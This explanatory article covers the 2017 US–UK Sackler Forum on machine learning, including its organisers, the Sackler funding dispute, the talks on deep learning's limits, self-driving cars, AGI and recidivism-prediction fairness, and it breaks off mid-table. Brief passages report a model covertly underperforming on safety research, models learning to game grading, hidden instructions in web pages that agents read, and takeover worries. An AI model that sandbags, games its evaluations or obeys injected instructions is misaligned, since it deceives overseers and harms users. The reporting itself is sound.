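# "The Frontiers of Machine Learning": the 2017 Sackler Forum of the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences

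## What was the forum, who organised it and who paid for it?

"The Frontiers of Machine Learning" was a scientific meeting that the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences held in Washington, D.C., on 31 January and 1 February 2017. Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computer systems learn from data instead of following rules that people write. Sixteen speakers described the technology, its uses and the legal and ethical problems it might cause. More than 60 people attended and more than 500 followed the webcast, according to *The Frontiers of Machine Learning* (2018), the National Academy of Sciences' 30-page summary of the talks and discussions.

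The Royal Society, whose charters date from the 1660s, is a self-governing fellowship of scientists and the UK's national academy. The US National Academy of Sciences is a private body that Congress established in 1863 to advise the nation on science and technology. Neither has the power to regulate, so their meetings can only inform policy.

### The forum series

The academies set up their joint series in 2008. Its aim was a lasting partnership between the scientific leaders of the two countries, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *About the US-UK Scientific Forum*. The first forum, held in London in December 2009, was about crop science and the problem of feeding nine billion people. The machine learning meeting was the seventh, according to the National Academy of Sciences' list of events. The meetings in between covered neuroscience and the law (2011), the modelling of climate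 and human systems (2012), the evidence for climate change (2014), cybersecurity (2014) and synthetic biology (2015). The synthetic biology meeting included gene drives, which are engineered genes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows.

The forum is meant to take place every year, alternate between the two countries and bring together 40 to 50 researchers, about half from each, to discuss a topic that the academies' officers choose. It has been less regular than that. The list has no forum for 2010, 2013 or 2016, both of the 2014 events took place in Washington, and 2017 had a second forum in October, in Buckinghamshire, on what to do with carbon dioxide.

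### The subject

Linda Casola, the rapporteur, opened the National Academy of Sciences summary of the forum with definitions, because people often use "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "robotics" interchangeably. She defined artificial intelligence as any method of programming computers to do things that would take intelligence if a person did them. An early example is a program that knows the rules of a board game and searches for a winning sequence of moves.

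Machine learning developed because such programs were hard to write by hand. Early researchers interviewed experts, such as doctors, and turned their answers into logical rules. These rules handled uncertainty badly, so researchers switched to models built on probabilities, but setting the probabilities by hand also proved very hard. A machine learning system instead estimates them from examples. For instance, an email program can learn to recognise spam from messages people have already marked as spam.

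The field has three main branches:

- In supervised learning every example comes with its right answer. The system makes a prediction, compares it with the answer, and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. In symbols, a model *f* with parameters *θ* turns an input *x* into a prediction *f*(*x*; *θ*), and training searches for the *θ* that makes the total error over all the examples as small as possible. A system that has seen many labelled photographs can then say what is in a new one.
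- Unsupervised learning has no answers to check against. The system looks for patterns that make some data points more alike than others, as when it sorts a heap of unlabelled photographs into groups.
- Reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error, with rewards for success and penalties for failure. AlphaGo, the program from the London laboratory DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, improved partly by playing against itself and being rewarded for wins.

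Deep learning can serve any of the three. It uses neural networks made of many layers of simple connected units. Casola explains in a footnote that each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, and that training sends the error backwards through the network to correct the weights. The footnote omits the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its sum. Without that function, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not. The summary's example of deep learning is speech recognition, which turns sound waves into plain text.

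These definitions still hold in 2026, although the boundaries between the branches are less clear. For example, developers of large language models first train them to predict text, using the text itself as the source of right answers, and then train them further with reinforcement learning.

### The programme and the people in the room

Peter Donnelly of the University of Oxford and Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, co-chaired the committee that planned the forum. Donnelly was also chairing the Royal Society's own study of machine learning at the time. The National Academy of Sciences lists seven other committee members: Tom Dietterich, Cynthia Dwork, Zoubin Ghahramani, Nathan Griffiths, Sofia Olhede, David Vladeck and Bin Yu. Five of the nine worked at American universities and four at British ones.

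They divided the two days into three sessions. Each speaker had 35 minutes, and each session ended with a panel of its speakers.

| Session | Purpose | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| The Frontiers of Machine Learning (31 January) | To review the state of the art and near-term applications | Vint Cerf and Greg Corrado (Google), Raquel Urtasun (Toronto), Zoubin Ghahramani (Cambridge), Devi Parikh (Georgia Tech) |
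| Machine Learning and Society (31 January and 1 February) | To explore what the technology means for society, including legal and ethical questions | Peter Stone (Texas at Austin), Cynthia Rudin (Duke), Charis Thompson (Berkeley), Richard Berk (Pennsylvania), Pam Dixon (World Privacy Forum), Karen Yeung (King's College London) |
| Machine Learning in Research and Commercial Communities (1 February) | To identify key areas of interest in universities and business | Gil McVean (Oxford), Jeff Schneider (Carnegie Mellon and Uber), Bin Yu (Berkeley), Susan Murphy (Michigan), John Langford (Microsoft Research) |

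Although the forum was a joint event, twelve speakers worked in the United States and only three, Ghahramani, Yeung and McVean, came from UK institutions. Urtasun worked in Canada. The audience was somewhat more balanced. Of the 64 people on the National Academy of Sciences' participant list, 13 were at British universities, five were in the Royal Society's delegation and three were from the British embassy and defence service. These 21 people made up about a third of the list, whereas the series aims for half. Eleven of the 64 came from the two host organisations. Two members of the planning committee, Dwork and Griffiths, are not on the list.

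Few of the participants came from companies, although according to the programme, businesses had done much of the field's research and development to date. Google sent Cerf and Corrado, Facebook sent Joaquin Candela, Microsoft Research sent Langford, and Jerome Pesenti came from BenevolentAI, a London company that applied AI to drug discovery. The programme lists Schneider under both Carnegie Mellon and Uber's self-driving car centre, but the participant list gives only the university. Nobody attended under the name of Amazon, Apple, IBM, DeepMind, which Google already owned, or OpenAI, then a non-profit a little over a year old. The academies did not publish the names of the webcast audience, so people from any of these firms may have been watching. Robohub's *The Frontiers of Machine Learning* (2017), a notice published on the first morning, invited viewers to email questions for a member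 of staff to read out if time allowed.

The arrangement of the sessions probably mattered more than the head count. All the company speakers appeared in the first and third sessions, on the technology and its commercial prospects. The session on society had five academics and one privacy advocate. Company staff could speak from the floor, but they had no formal slot requiring them to answer the criticisms.

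Six participants came from US defence and intelligence bodies: two from the Department of Defense, two from the Office of Naval Research, one from the Department of the Navy and one from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. None of them gave a talk, and the National Academy of Sciences' programme has no item on military uses. The Office of Naval Research funds a lot of basic research in universities, which may explain why its two officials came. The only civilian US agency on the participant list is the National Science Foundation, which also funds research. No one was listed as coming from a court, a police force, or a regulator of cars, medicines or consumer markets, although the talks dealt with criminal sentencing, self-driving vehicles and health care.

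### The status of the summary

Casola wrote the summary from the presentations and discussions, with help from six colleagues. Members of the planning committee commented on a draft, but the academy did not ask them to endorse the text. The summary carries a notice that it does not reflect a consensus of the participants or the views of the meeting's sponsors.

A consensus study is a different kind of document, for which the National Academies, the umbrella body that includes the National Academy of Sciences, appoint a committee to examine the evidence and agree on conclusions and recommendations. According to a notice in an older report by the Committee on Science, Engineering, and Public Policy, the academies choose the panel for its competence and balance, and a separate group reviews the result. The National Academy of Medicine (2023), a sister academy, explained in its answers to questions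 about the Sackler money that the National Academies also exclude people with a financial conflict of interest from such committees unless the conflict is unavoidable.

The forum had none of these procedures and did not need them, since it was not trying to reach a verdict. The timetable consisted of talks and panels, with no time set aside for agreeing on a text. The people who reviewed the draft had also planned the meeting, and two of them, Ghahramani and Yu, had spoken at it. The academies could produce something more definite from a forum when they wanted to. For the fourth forum, in 2014, a joint team of climate scientists wrote a short reference booklet for policymakers.

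A statement in the summary is therefore best read as something a participant said or the rapporteur wrote, and it is often hard to tell which. The opening chapter names no speaker. It describes the Automatic Statistician, a project to automate data analysis, as one possible answer to the shortage of data scientists, without mentioning that the project came from Ghahramani's research group.

### The Sackler money

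The meeting's full name was the Raymond and Beverly Sackler U.S.-U.K. Scientific Forum, after the couple whose foundation had endowed the series. Lab Manager's *Raymond and Beverly Sackler Establish USA-UK Scientific Forum*, a report on the original gift, identified Raymond Sackler as a founder and board member of Purdue Pharma. Purdue made OxyContin, the opioid painkiller that helped start an epidemic of addiction and overdose in the United States.

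Members of the Sackler family gave the National Academy of Sciences about $19 million over the years, according to an April 2023 New York Times story that Artdaily republished as *National Academies members demand answers about Sacklers donations*. About $5 million came from Jillian Sackler, whose husband Arthur died years before OxyContin went on sale. The other $14 million or so came from the branch of the family that ran Purdue, which began giving in 2008, the year the forum series was founded. Of that, $10 million went to launch a research prize in 2015, leaving roughly $4 million for the forums and everything else this branch supported.

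Nobody appears to have shown, or even alleged, that the Sacklers influenced the content of the machine learning forum. The academies' officers chose the topics, a committee of academics planned the event, and Purdue had no obvious stake in it. Critics objected to the National Academies advising the US government on opioid policy while holding the family's money, and to the financial ties between Purdue and some members of their opioid committees. The National Academies replied, in their *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS*, that Sackler funds had never supported an advisory study on those issues. The National Academy of Medicine listed the US–UK forum among the things the money had paid for.

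In October 2017, eight months after the machine learning meeting, the social scientist Robert Hauser wrote to two senior officials to question the academy's willingness to hold events, including forums, in the Sackler family's name. He and the economist Angus Deaton, both members of the academy, urged it to break the connection. According to Artdaily, an official replied within four minutes that the academy's council had already discussed the matter that summer, and the two men felt dismissed. In the foreword to the meeting's summary, published the next year, the presidents of both academies thanked the foundation for its ["inspired generosity"].

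The council froze the funds in 2019. Since then the academy has paid the American share of the forum's costs from its own endowment, and the series has dropped the Sackler name. The frozen money stayed invested and had grown to about $31 million by late 2021. After the New York Times drew attention to it in April 2023, more than 75 members, including eight Nobel laureates, signed a letter asking why the academy had neither returned the money nor found another use for it.

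The terms of the gifts restricted what the academy could do with them, so on 11 April 2024 it petitioned the Superior Court of the District of Columbia to lift those restrictions. The National Academies' *NAS Seeks Court's Relief to Rename and Repurpose Sackler Funds* (2024) describes the plan to merge four Sackler funds into a single "Fund for Science and the Public Good", which would support work on misinformation, the opioid epidemic and other social crises. A spokesman for Raymond Sackler's family called the filing unnecessary and said the family would have agreed if asked, according to *National Sciences Academy Asks Court to Strip Sackler Name From Endowment*, The Culture Newspaper's repost of the New York Times report. No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling since.

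The family's connection with Purdue has legally ended. In November 2025 a court approved a bankruptcy plan that passes the business to a new company under an independent non-profit foundation (New York State Attorney General, *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan*, 2025). The forum series, which has outlived its first donors, returned to AI in 2024. Its latest meeting, on ocean systems, took place in May 2026 (Royal Society, *2026 US-UK Scientific Forum on Shifts and Tipping Points in Ocean Systems*, 2026).

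## What did the speakers say machine learning could and could not do?

Ten of the sixteen speakers talked about the technology itself, in the first and third sessions. They described systems that did single tasks very well, sometimes better than people, but had little common sense and could give wrong answers with high confidence. Jessica Montgomery, a policy adviser at the academy, reported some of their remarks in a blog post for the Royal Society (2017) and mentioned that videos of the talks were online. Several speakers gave talks with the same titles elsewhere around the same time. The abstracts and transcripts of those talks have more detail, but the Washington versions may have been slightly different.

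### Deep but narrow

Vint Cerf, a Google vice president who co-designed the internet's basic communication rules, opened the forum with "I Know it's an Idiot but it's MY Artificial Idiot!" According to the Royal Society post, he described machine learning systems' abilities as deep but narrow. A program could translate text or recognise images well without being able to reason like a person. Cerf saw such programs as tools that extend human abilities rather than imitations of human intelligence.

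Cerf made the same joke at a technology summit that spring. According to Konkel's *Father of the Internet* (2017), he argued that AI systems are only as smart as the people who interact with them. His example was a Microsoft chatbot that picked up bad behaviour from Twitter users. The chatbot could copy patterns of language, but it lacked the wider understanding needed to reject bad ones. Cerf also said he would not sit in his programmable massage chair at home, in case a glitch made it crush him. Two years later he added that these systems "tend to be brittle in ways we can't predict", according to Purdue University's *Google's Cerf*. When failures are unpredictable, users cannot avoid the situations that cause them.

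Greg Corrado, also of Google, pointed out that people would not naturally call many uses of machine learning intelligent. He considered learning a necessary step towards intelligence, but not all of it.

Devi Parikh of Georgia Tech worked on a harder test of understanding, visual question answering. *Words, Pictures, and Common Sense* (Parikh, 2015) described the task, in which a system receives a picture and a question about it in ordinary language. To answer, the system may need vision, factual knowledge or common sense, and it must work out which.

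The leading systems are no longer "narrow". A single model can now write software, interpret images and carry out long tasks as an agent. The Remote Labor Index measures this breadth by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The leading systems are still not reliable, however. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026).

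### Learning as probability

Zoubin Ghahramani of the University of Cambridge outlined the standard problems that machine learning can address. Ghahramani (2017) described them in an Oxford lecture five weeks after the forum, with the same title as his Washington talk. Classification puts an item into one of several categories, and regression predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. Clustering groups similar items. Dimensionality reduction replaces many measurements with a few that keep the important information. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. The sixth is reinforcement learning. Most applications are a form of one of these six problems.

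The main part of the lecture was about uncertainty. Ghahramani wanted a model to express all its uncertainty as probabilities and to update them with Bayes' rule. For a model *m* with parameters *θ* and observed data *D*, the rule is:

P(*θ* | *D*, *m*) = P(*D* | *θ*, *m*) × P(*θ* | *m*) / P(*D* | *m*)

The prior, P(*θ* | *m*), is the plausibility of each setting of the parameters before the data arrive. The likelihood, P(*D* | *θ*, *m*), is the probability of the data under that setting. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, P(*θ* | *D*, *m*), the updated belief. To predict something new, the method averages the predictions of all possible settings, weighted by the posterior, instead of picking the single best setting as ordinary training does.

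The denominator, P(*D* | *m*), is useful in its own right for comparing models fairly. Ghahramani imagined two biologists, one with a model of 17 adjustable parameters and the other with a model of three. If each tunes the parameters to fit the data, the larger model has an unfair advantage. P(*D* | *m*) instead averages the fit over every parameter setting that the prior allows. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible results, so it scores well only if fitting the data requires that flexibility.

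The practical aim was calibration. If a self-driving car's software estimates a 0.1 chance of a pedestrian ahead, there should be a pedestrian in about 10 per cent of such cases, so that the car can act sensibly on the estimate. The drawback is that nobody can calculate the average exactly for a network with millions of weights, and researchers had been working on approximations since the late 1980s. Ghahramani presented the approach as compatible with deep learning.

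He also complained that machine learning was not very automatic, because well-paid engineers still spent much of their time adjusting it by hand. His group's answer was the Automatic Statistician, which takes a user's data, searches a large space of possible models, scores them with a measure such as P(*D* | *m*), and writes a report of five to ten pages explaining the best one in English. General-purpose AI agents can now analyse data on request, but they do not necessarily search as systematically. In Epoch AI's tests, AI models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

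Ghahramani's interest in these problems was partly commercial. He said at Oxford that he had spent the previous three months helping to set up Uber's AI laboratory. So this work had already begun when he spoke in Washington, though the forum's programme lists only his Cambridge post.

### Six weaknesses of deep learning

A footnote in the National Academy of Sciences summary lists six weaknesses of deep learning: it needs a lot of data and a lot of computing power, represents uncertainty badly, is easy to fool, is hard to optimise, and is opaque. Ghahramani gave the same six in the same order at Oxford, so the list very probably came from his forum talk, though the footnote does not name him.

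A large network often needed millions of training examples. Ghahramani remarked that statisticians might have expected networks with so many parameters to need even more. Developers still train today's models on enormous collections of text and images, but a trained model can often take on a new task from a short instruction or a handful of examples, so its users often need little data of their own.

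Computing power is still a major expense for developers, but it has become much cheaper for users. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

Neural networks handle uncertainty poorly, so they can give a wrong answer with high confidence, especially when an input is unlike their training data. Ghahramani thought mistakes were acceptable in themselves, but confident mistakes leave users unable to tell when to trust the system, which rules it out for medicine or driving. Models still have this weakness, to very different degrees. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models guess when they cannot answer a factual question correctly. The rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the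 Intelligence Index...*, November 2026) and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

Adversarial examples are inputs designed to cause an error. (The footnote has "oppositional examples", apparently a slip.) Changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make a network confidently misidentify what is in it. The problem also affects language models, since an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. Developers have reduced the problem but not solved it.

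Optimisation is difficult because adjusting a neural network's weights to reduce its error is like walking downhill in fog. In a convex problem, which has a single valley, this always leads to the bottom, but a neural network's error has many valleys and flat stretches, so the walk can stop before the lowest point. The designer must also choose the number of layers and many other settings. Optimisation is probably the weakness that has shrunk most, because developers now have well-tested recipes for training very large networks.

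Opacity means that nobody can tell from the network's weights why it produced an output. At the forum, this mattered most in the talks on criminal justice, and it is still a problem for the companies that build the models. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this. The company could not find the exact cause.

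### Trusting results and acting on them

Bin Yu, a statistician at Berkeley, offered three tests for any conclusion drawn from data: predictability, stability and computability (Yu, 2017, *Three principles of data science*). Predictability means that a model should correctly forecast data it has not seen, which only works if the future resembles the past. Stability means that the conclusion should hold after reasonable changes to the data or the model. If leaving out a tenth of the patients makes a different gene appear to cause the disease, the original finding was unreliable. Computability means that an algorithm can do the work in a feasible time. The other two tests are of no practical use without it.

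Yu illustrated the principles with two neuroscience projects. One used scans of people's brain activity to reconstruct the films they were watching, and she added stability to the predictive models so that researchers could interpret them. The other combined three image recognition networks to predict the responses of single neurons in a part of the visual cortex.

Stability is the most distinctive of the three principles, because machine learning researchers had concentrated on prediction. It is a minimum requirement, as Yu said, and does not prove that a conclusion is true. If a hospital's records leave out poor patients, every sample from those records will have the same gap, so a wrong conclusion may look stable. Yu later developed the principles into a procedure in which analysts document their choices, according to a University of Washington seminar notice.

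Even a trustworthy prediction does not show which action to take, because that depends on what would have happened after a different action. Susan Murphy of the University of Michigan studied this problem in phone apps that encourage healthy behaviour. The National Academy of Medicine's *Innovative health care delivery* explains that in a micro-randomised trial, researchers repeatedly assign a treatment at random to the same person to learn when it helps. Murphy's *Challenges in Developing Learning Algorithms to Personalize Treatment in Real Time* described algorithms that adjust the treatment to each user as the results come in.

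John Langford of Microsoft Research applied similar ideas to websites. He helped build the system described in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016). The system chooses, for example, which news story to show a visitor. It sometimes chooses at random, and records the probability *p* of each choice along with the reward *r*, such as a click. To estimate how a different rule would have performed, it adds up *r*/*p* for the visits where that rule would have made the same choice, and divides by the total number of visits. The system can therefore test a huge number of rules on one set of records, without a new experiment for each. The paper's abstract reports 25–30 per cent more clicks in two live deployments and 18 per cent more revenue in a third, but its introduction gives the range of improvements as 14–25 per cent.

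Gil McVean of Oxford spoke about combining genetic data with health records to find the causes of disease and design new treatments. He was describing the work of Genomics plc, a company he had founded with three Oxford colleagues. One of them was Peter Donnelly, the forum's co-chair, according to Genomics plc's *Where we're from*. The programme lists McVean, like Ghahramani, only under his university, so business was better represented at the forum than the affiliations suggest.

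### Self-driving cars

Raquel Urtasun of the University of Toronto and Jeff Schneider of Carnegie Mellon and Uber spoke about self-driving cars. According to the Royal Society post, they said such cars could reduce accidents, congestion and environmental damage, and could help people without access to transport.

Most developers of self-driving cars used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, together with maps that people had annotated by hand. In *Towards Affordable Self-driving Cars*, a talk from late 2016, Urtasun argued that this was too expensive and would not scale, because the maps had to be detailed and constantly up to date. Her group used cameras instead. Two cameras side by side can measure depth, as a pair of eyes does, and changes between successive frames show how objects are moving. The group also built detailed maps from images alone.

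A self-driving car contains many components that learn, and a change in one alters the conditions in which the others work. Schneider (2017), in *Active Optimization and Self Driving Cars*, concluded that these components would always need tuning. Active optimisation helps by using the results of earlier experiments to choose the next one, which matters when every test is expensive. It can also combine tests of different accuracy, such as a cheap simulation and an expensive drive on a real road.

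The National Academy of Sciences summary lists further obstacles for self-driving cars. Engineers needed better ways to measure how serious a driving error is, since a head-on collision is much worse than running a red light. The cars also had trouble with three-dimensional perception, bad weather and poor light. Pedestrians often make eye contact with a driver before crossing, which they can't do when there is no driver, and the unwritten rules of the road differ between countries. Participants also asked whether existing safety standards would be enough.

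The summary is more cautious about traffic than the two speakers. Driverless cars might put more vehicles on the road, lengthen commutes and encourage urban sprawl. Or fewer people might own cars and more might share rides, which would reduce traffic and free car parks for other uses. Driverless cars make journeys less tiring, which gives people a reason to travel further, whereas a reduction in traffic depends on passengers being willing to share. Better software cannot determine which outcome occurs, and driverless taxis are still too small a part of traffic to show which is more likely.

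Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened its service near Phoenix to the general public in October 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. Its cars use the expensive approach, lidar and detailed maps. Tesla's camera-based taxi service came later, starting in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and in December 2020 the company agreed to sell its self-driving division. By 2019 Schneider was describing the biggest remaining challenges as handling rare events on the road, turning a demonstration into a viable business, and proving that the cars were safe.

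### Artificial general intelligence

The National Academy of Sciences summary has one paragraph on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI whose breadth of ability matches or exceeds that of humans. It says that some scholars expect such systems to improve themselves and so quickly overtake people, but that most researchers see "no technical basis" for this concern and do not regard human-level ability as a critical threshold. These researchers worry that the subject draws attention away from making AI behave correctly, safely and reliably in the near term. The paragraph cites no evidence about what most researchers think. The Royal Society report of April 2017 was more guarded, saying only that human-level AI was "still some time from being delivered" and that nobody could be sure when it would come.

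Better evidence was available before the summary came out. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and released the results in May 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 replied. They asked respondents about the argument that a feedback loop, in which AI does nearly all research, could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About half of those who answered thought the argument unlikely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent gave it an even chance, and 29 per cent thought it likely. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than humans within two years of matching them.

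The summary was therefore right that most researchers doubted a rapid takeoff, but wrong that most saw no basis for it, since only about a quarter put the argument's chance of being right at 20 per cent or less. The survey better supports the point about distraction. Grace and colleagues asked about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a very capable system with a badly chosen goal could do great harm. About 70 per cent of respondents called this at least a moderately important problem, but 63 per cent thought working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

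These figures are rough. Only about one in five researchers replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more willing to reply. The answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but put the full automation of every occupation 122 years away.

People fear rapid self-improvement because AI research is a task that AI might learn to do. If a program did it as well as the best researchers, a company could run thousands of copies, and every improvement would speed up the next. Sceptics replied that research needs experiments and computing power as well as ideas, and that improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out. They also objected that intelligence is not a single scale. AlphaGo was far better than people at Go, but that skill didn't enable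 it to design a better AlphaGo. This is a good reason to doubt that human-level ability in general would set off rapid self-improvement, though human-level ability at AI research still might.

Progress since then has been faster than the respondents expected. They predicted that AI would need more than 40 years to do publishable mathematical research. In May 2026, ten years after the survey, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem from 1946 (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, 2026).

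The evidence on self-improvement is less clear. The testing organisation METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that since early 2026 OpenAI's models had improved about seven times faster at predicting text than they had from 2022 to 2025. This is consistent with AI speeding up AI research but does not prove it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in ability. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the sceptics' point about bottlenecks.

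Prominent researchers and company leaders now talk openly about losing control of AI. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies deep learning, said at the same event that people do not know how to control a superintelligent system (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). Christiano's argument starts from a fault in how current systems learn, so it does not fit the summary's division between near-term safety and distant speculation.

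Later that month Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

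Other researchers still expect a slower course. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence.

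## What did the forum say about effects on society and about governance?

The forum's second session was about the effects of machine learning on society and how to govern it. Two of the six speakers, Cynthia Rudin and Richard Berk, both spoke about predicting which offenders will commit another crime. Peter Stone and Charis Thompson covered broader subjects, and Pam Dixon and Karen Yeung spoke about law and regulation.

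### Everyday life

Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a talk called "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030". He had chaired a panel that published a report with the same title in September 2016 for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project. The panel considered how AI might change a typical North American city in eight areas, including transport, health care, education, policing and work. It expected each application to need years of specialised research. Since then, people have started using the same general-purpose models for work in many of these areas.

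Thompson, a Berkeley scholar who had written books on fertility medicine and stem cell research, spoke on "Protecting and Enhancing Our Humanity in an Age of Machine Learning". The title suggests that she saw benefits as well as threats, but the Royal Society's post about the forum does not mention her talk.

In the last chapter of the National Academy of Sciences summary, Linda Casola warned of "algorithmic bubbles". If software gives people only information that fits their existing beliefs, parts of society might stop talking to each other. Later evidence suggests this effect is weaker than many people feared. In an experiment published in 2023, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the like-minded content that Facebook users saw by about a third during the 2020 US election, and found no measurable change in their political attitudes. The experiment lasted three months, so it can't rule out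 a slower effect.

Casola also suggested involving more kinds of people in developing the technology and setting policy. For example, unions could speak for workers whose jobs might change, and historians could describe earlier periods of rapid technological change.

### Simple scorecards or complex forecasts

American parole boards have used statistics to predict reoffending since the 1920s. By 2017 researchers disagreed about whether machine learning did this better than simple methods, and whether any improvement justified using a model that nobody could interpret.

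Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for readable models. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) compared nine methods on the records of 33,796 people released from prison in 15 American states in 1994. Each method predicted whether a person would be arrested within three years, using up to 48 yes-or-no facts such as age group and past arrests, but not race.

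Their own method produces a scorecard with at most eight items. A computer searches for the whole-number points from −10 to 10 that give the fewest errors on the training records, and a judge can add up the points by hand. The scorecard for predicting an arrest of any kind adds two points for being 18 to 24 at release, two for five or more earlier arrests, and one for an earlier arrest for a misdemeanour (a minor crime). It subtracts one point for no earlier arrests and one for being 40 or older. A total above one predicts a new arrest.

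A 22-year-old with one earlier misdemeanour arrest therefore scores three and counts as high risk, while a 45-year-old with the same record scores zero. Anyone can see that the scores differ only because of age, and a defence lawyer can argue about whether age should count.

Zeng and colleagues compared the methods by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing scores 0.50 and perfect ranking scores 1.

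| Type of new arrest | Scorecard | Random forest | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Drugs | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Sexual violence | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Fatal violence | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The scorecard came within 0.02 of the best method on every outcome except fatal violence. Zeng and colleagues reasoned that many different models can fit such data about equally well, so one of them may be simple. But none of the methods was very accurate. The scorecard for any crime correctly flagged 77 per cent of the people who were later arrested, but also wrongly flagged 45 per cent of the others.

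Berk, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, had used random forests for many of his forecasts, including one of murders by people on probation or parole. A random forest combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, each built from a random sample of the records, so nobody can trace by hand how it reaches a forecast. But it can find patterns no one thought to look for. It might show, for instance, that an early first arrest matters much more for young men than for older ones.

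Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), including the forum's co-chair Michael Kearns, argued in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that machine learning can predict far better than older methods when the relationships in the data are complex, and about equally well when they are simple. Their claim is compatible with Rudin's results, because her data may have contained few complex relationships. Her records had no employment history and very little on education, and richer data might have favoured Berk's methods.

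Predicting fatal violence looks like the best case for complex models, but the evidence is weak. Only 0.7 per cent of the prisoners had a new arrest for fatal violence, including about 80 people in the third of the records kept for testing. Ridge regression, an older method that adds up weighted factors, scored 0.68 without the limit of eight whole numbers, so that limit probably caused most of the scorecard's shortfall. The random forest did no better than guessing, perhaps because it is hard to tune for such rare events.

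*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) mentions a randomised trial in which Philadelphia's probation department evaluated a tool from Berk's group. The department found that it could supervise low-risk people less without a significant rise in reoffending. This is good evidence that forecasts can be useful, but the trial didn't test whether a simple scorecard would have done just as well.

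When two models are about equally accurate, the readable one is the better choice for a court, because a defendant can check it for mistakes. Rudin (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote that organisations choose opaque models anyway because these are easier to make money from and to build.

### Why a tool cannot be fair in every way

A readable model can still treat groups differently. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

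*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both statements could be true. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants reoffended within two years, against 39 per cent of white defendants. When reoffending rates differ like this, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both groups must make mistakes at rates that differ between them.

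An invented example shows why. In Group A, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend, and in Group B, 200 of 1,000 do. In each group, a tool flags 60 per cent of the people who reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffenders missed (false negatives) | 200 | 80 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged (false positives) | 200 | 80 |
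| Non-reoffenders not flagged | 300 | 720 |
| False negative rate | 40% (200 of 500) | 40% (80 of 200) |
| False positive rate | 40% (200 of 500) | 10% (80 of 800) |

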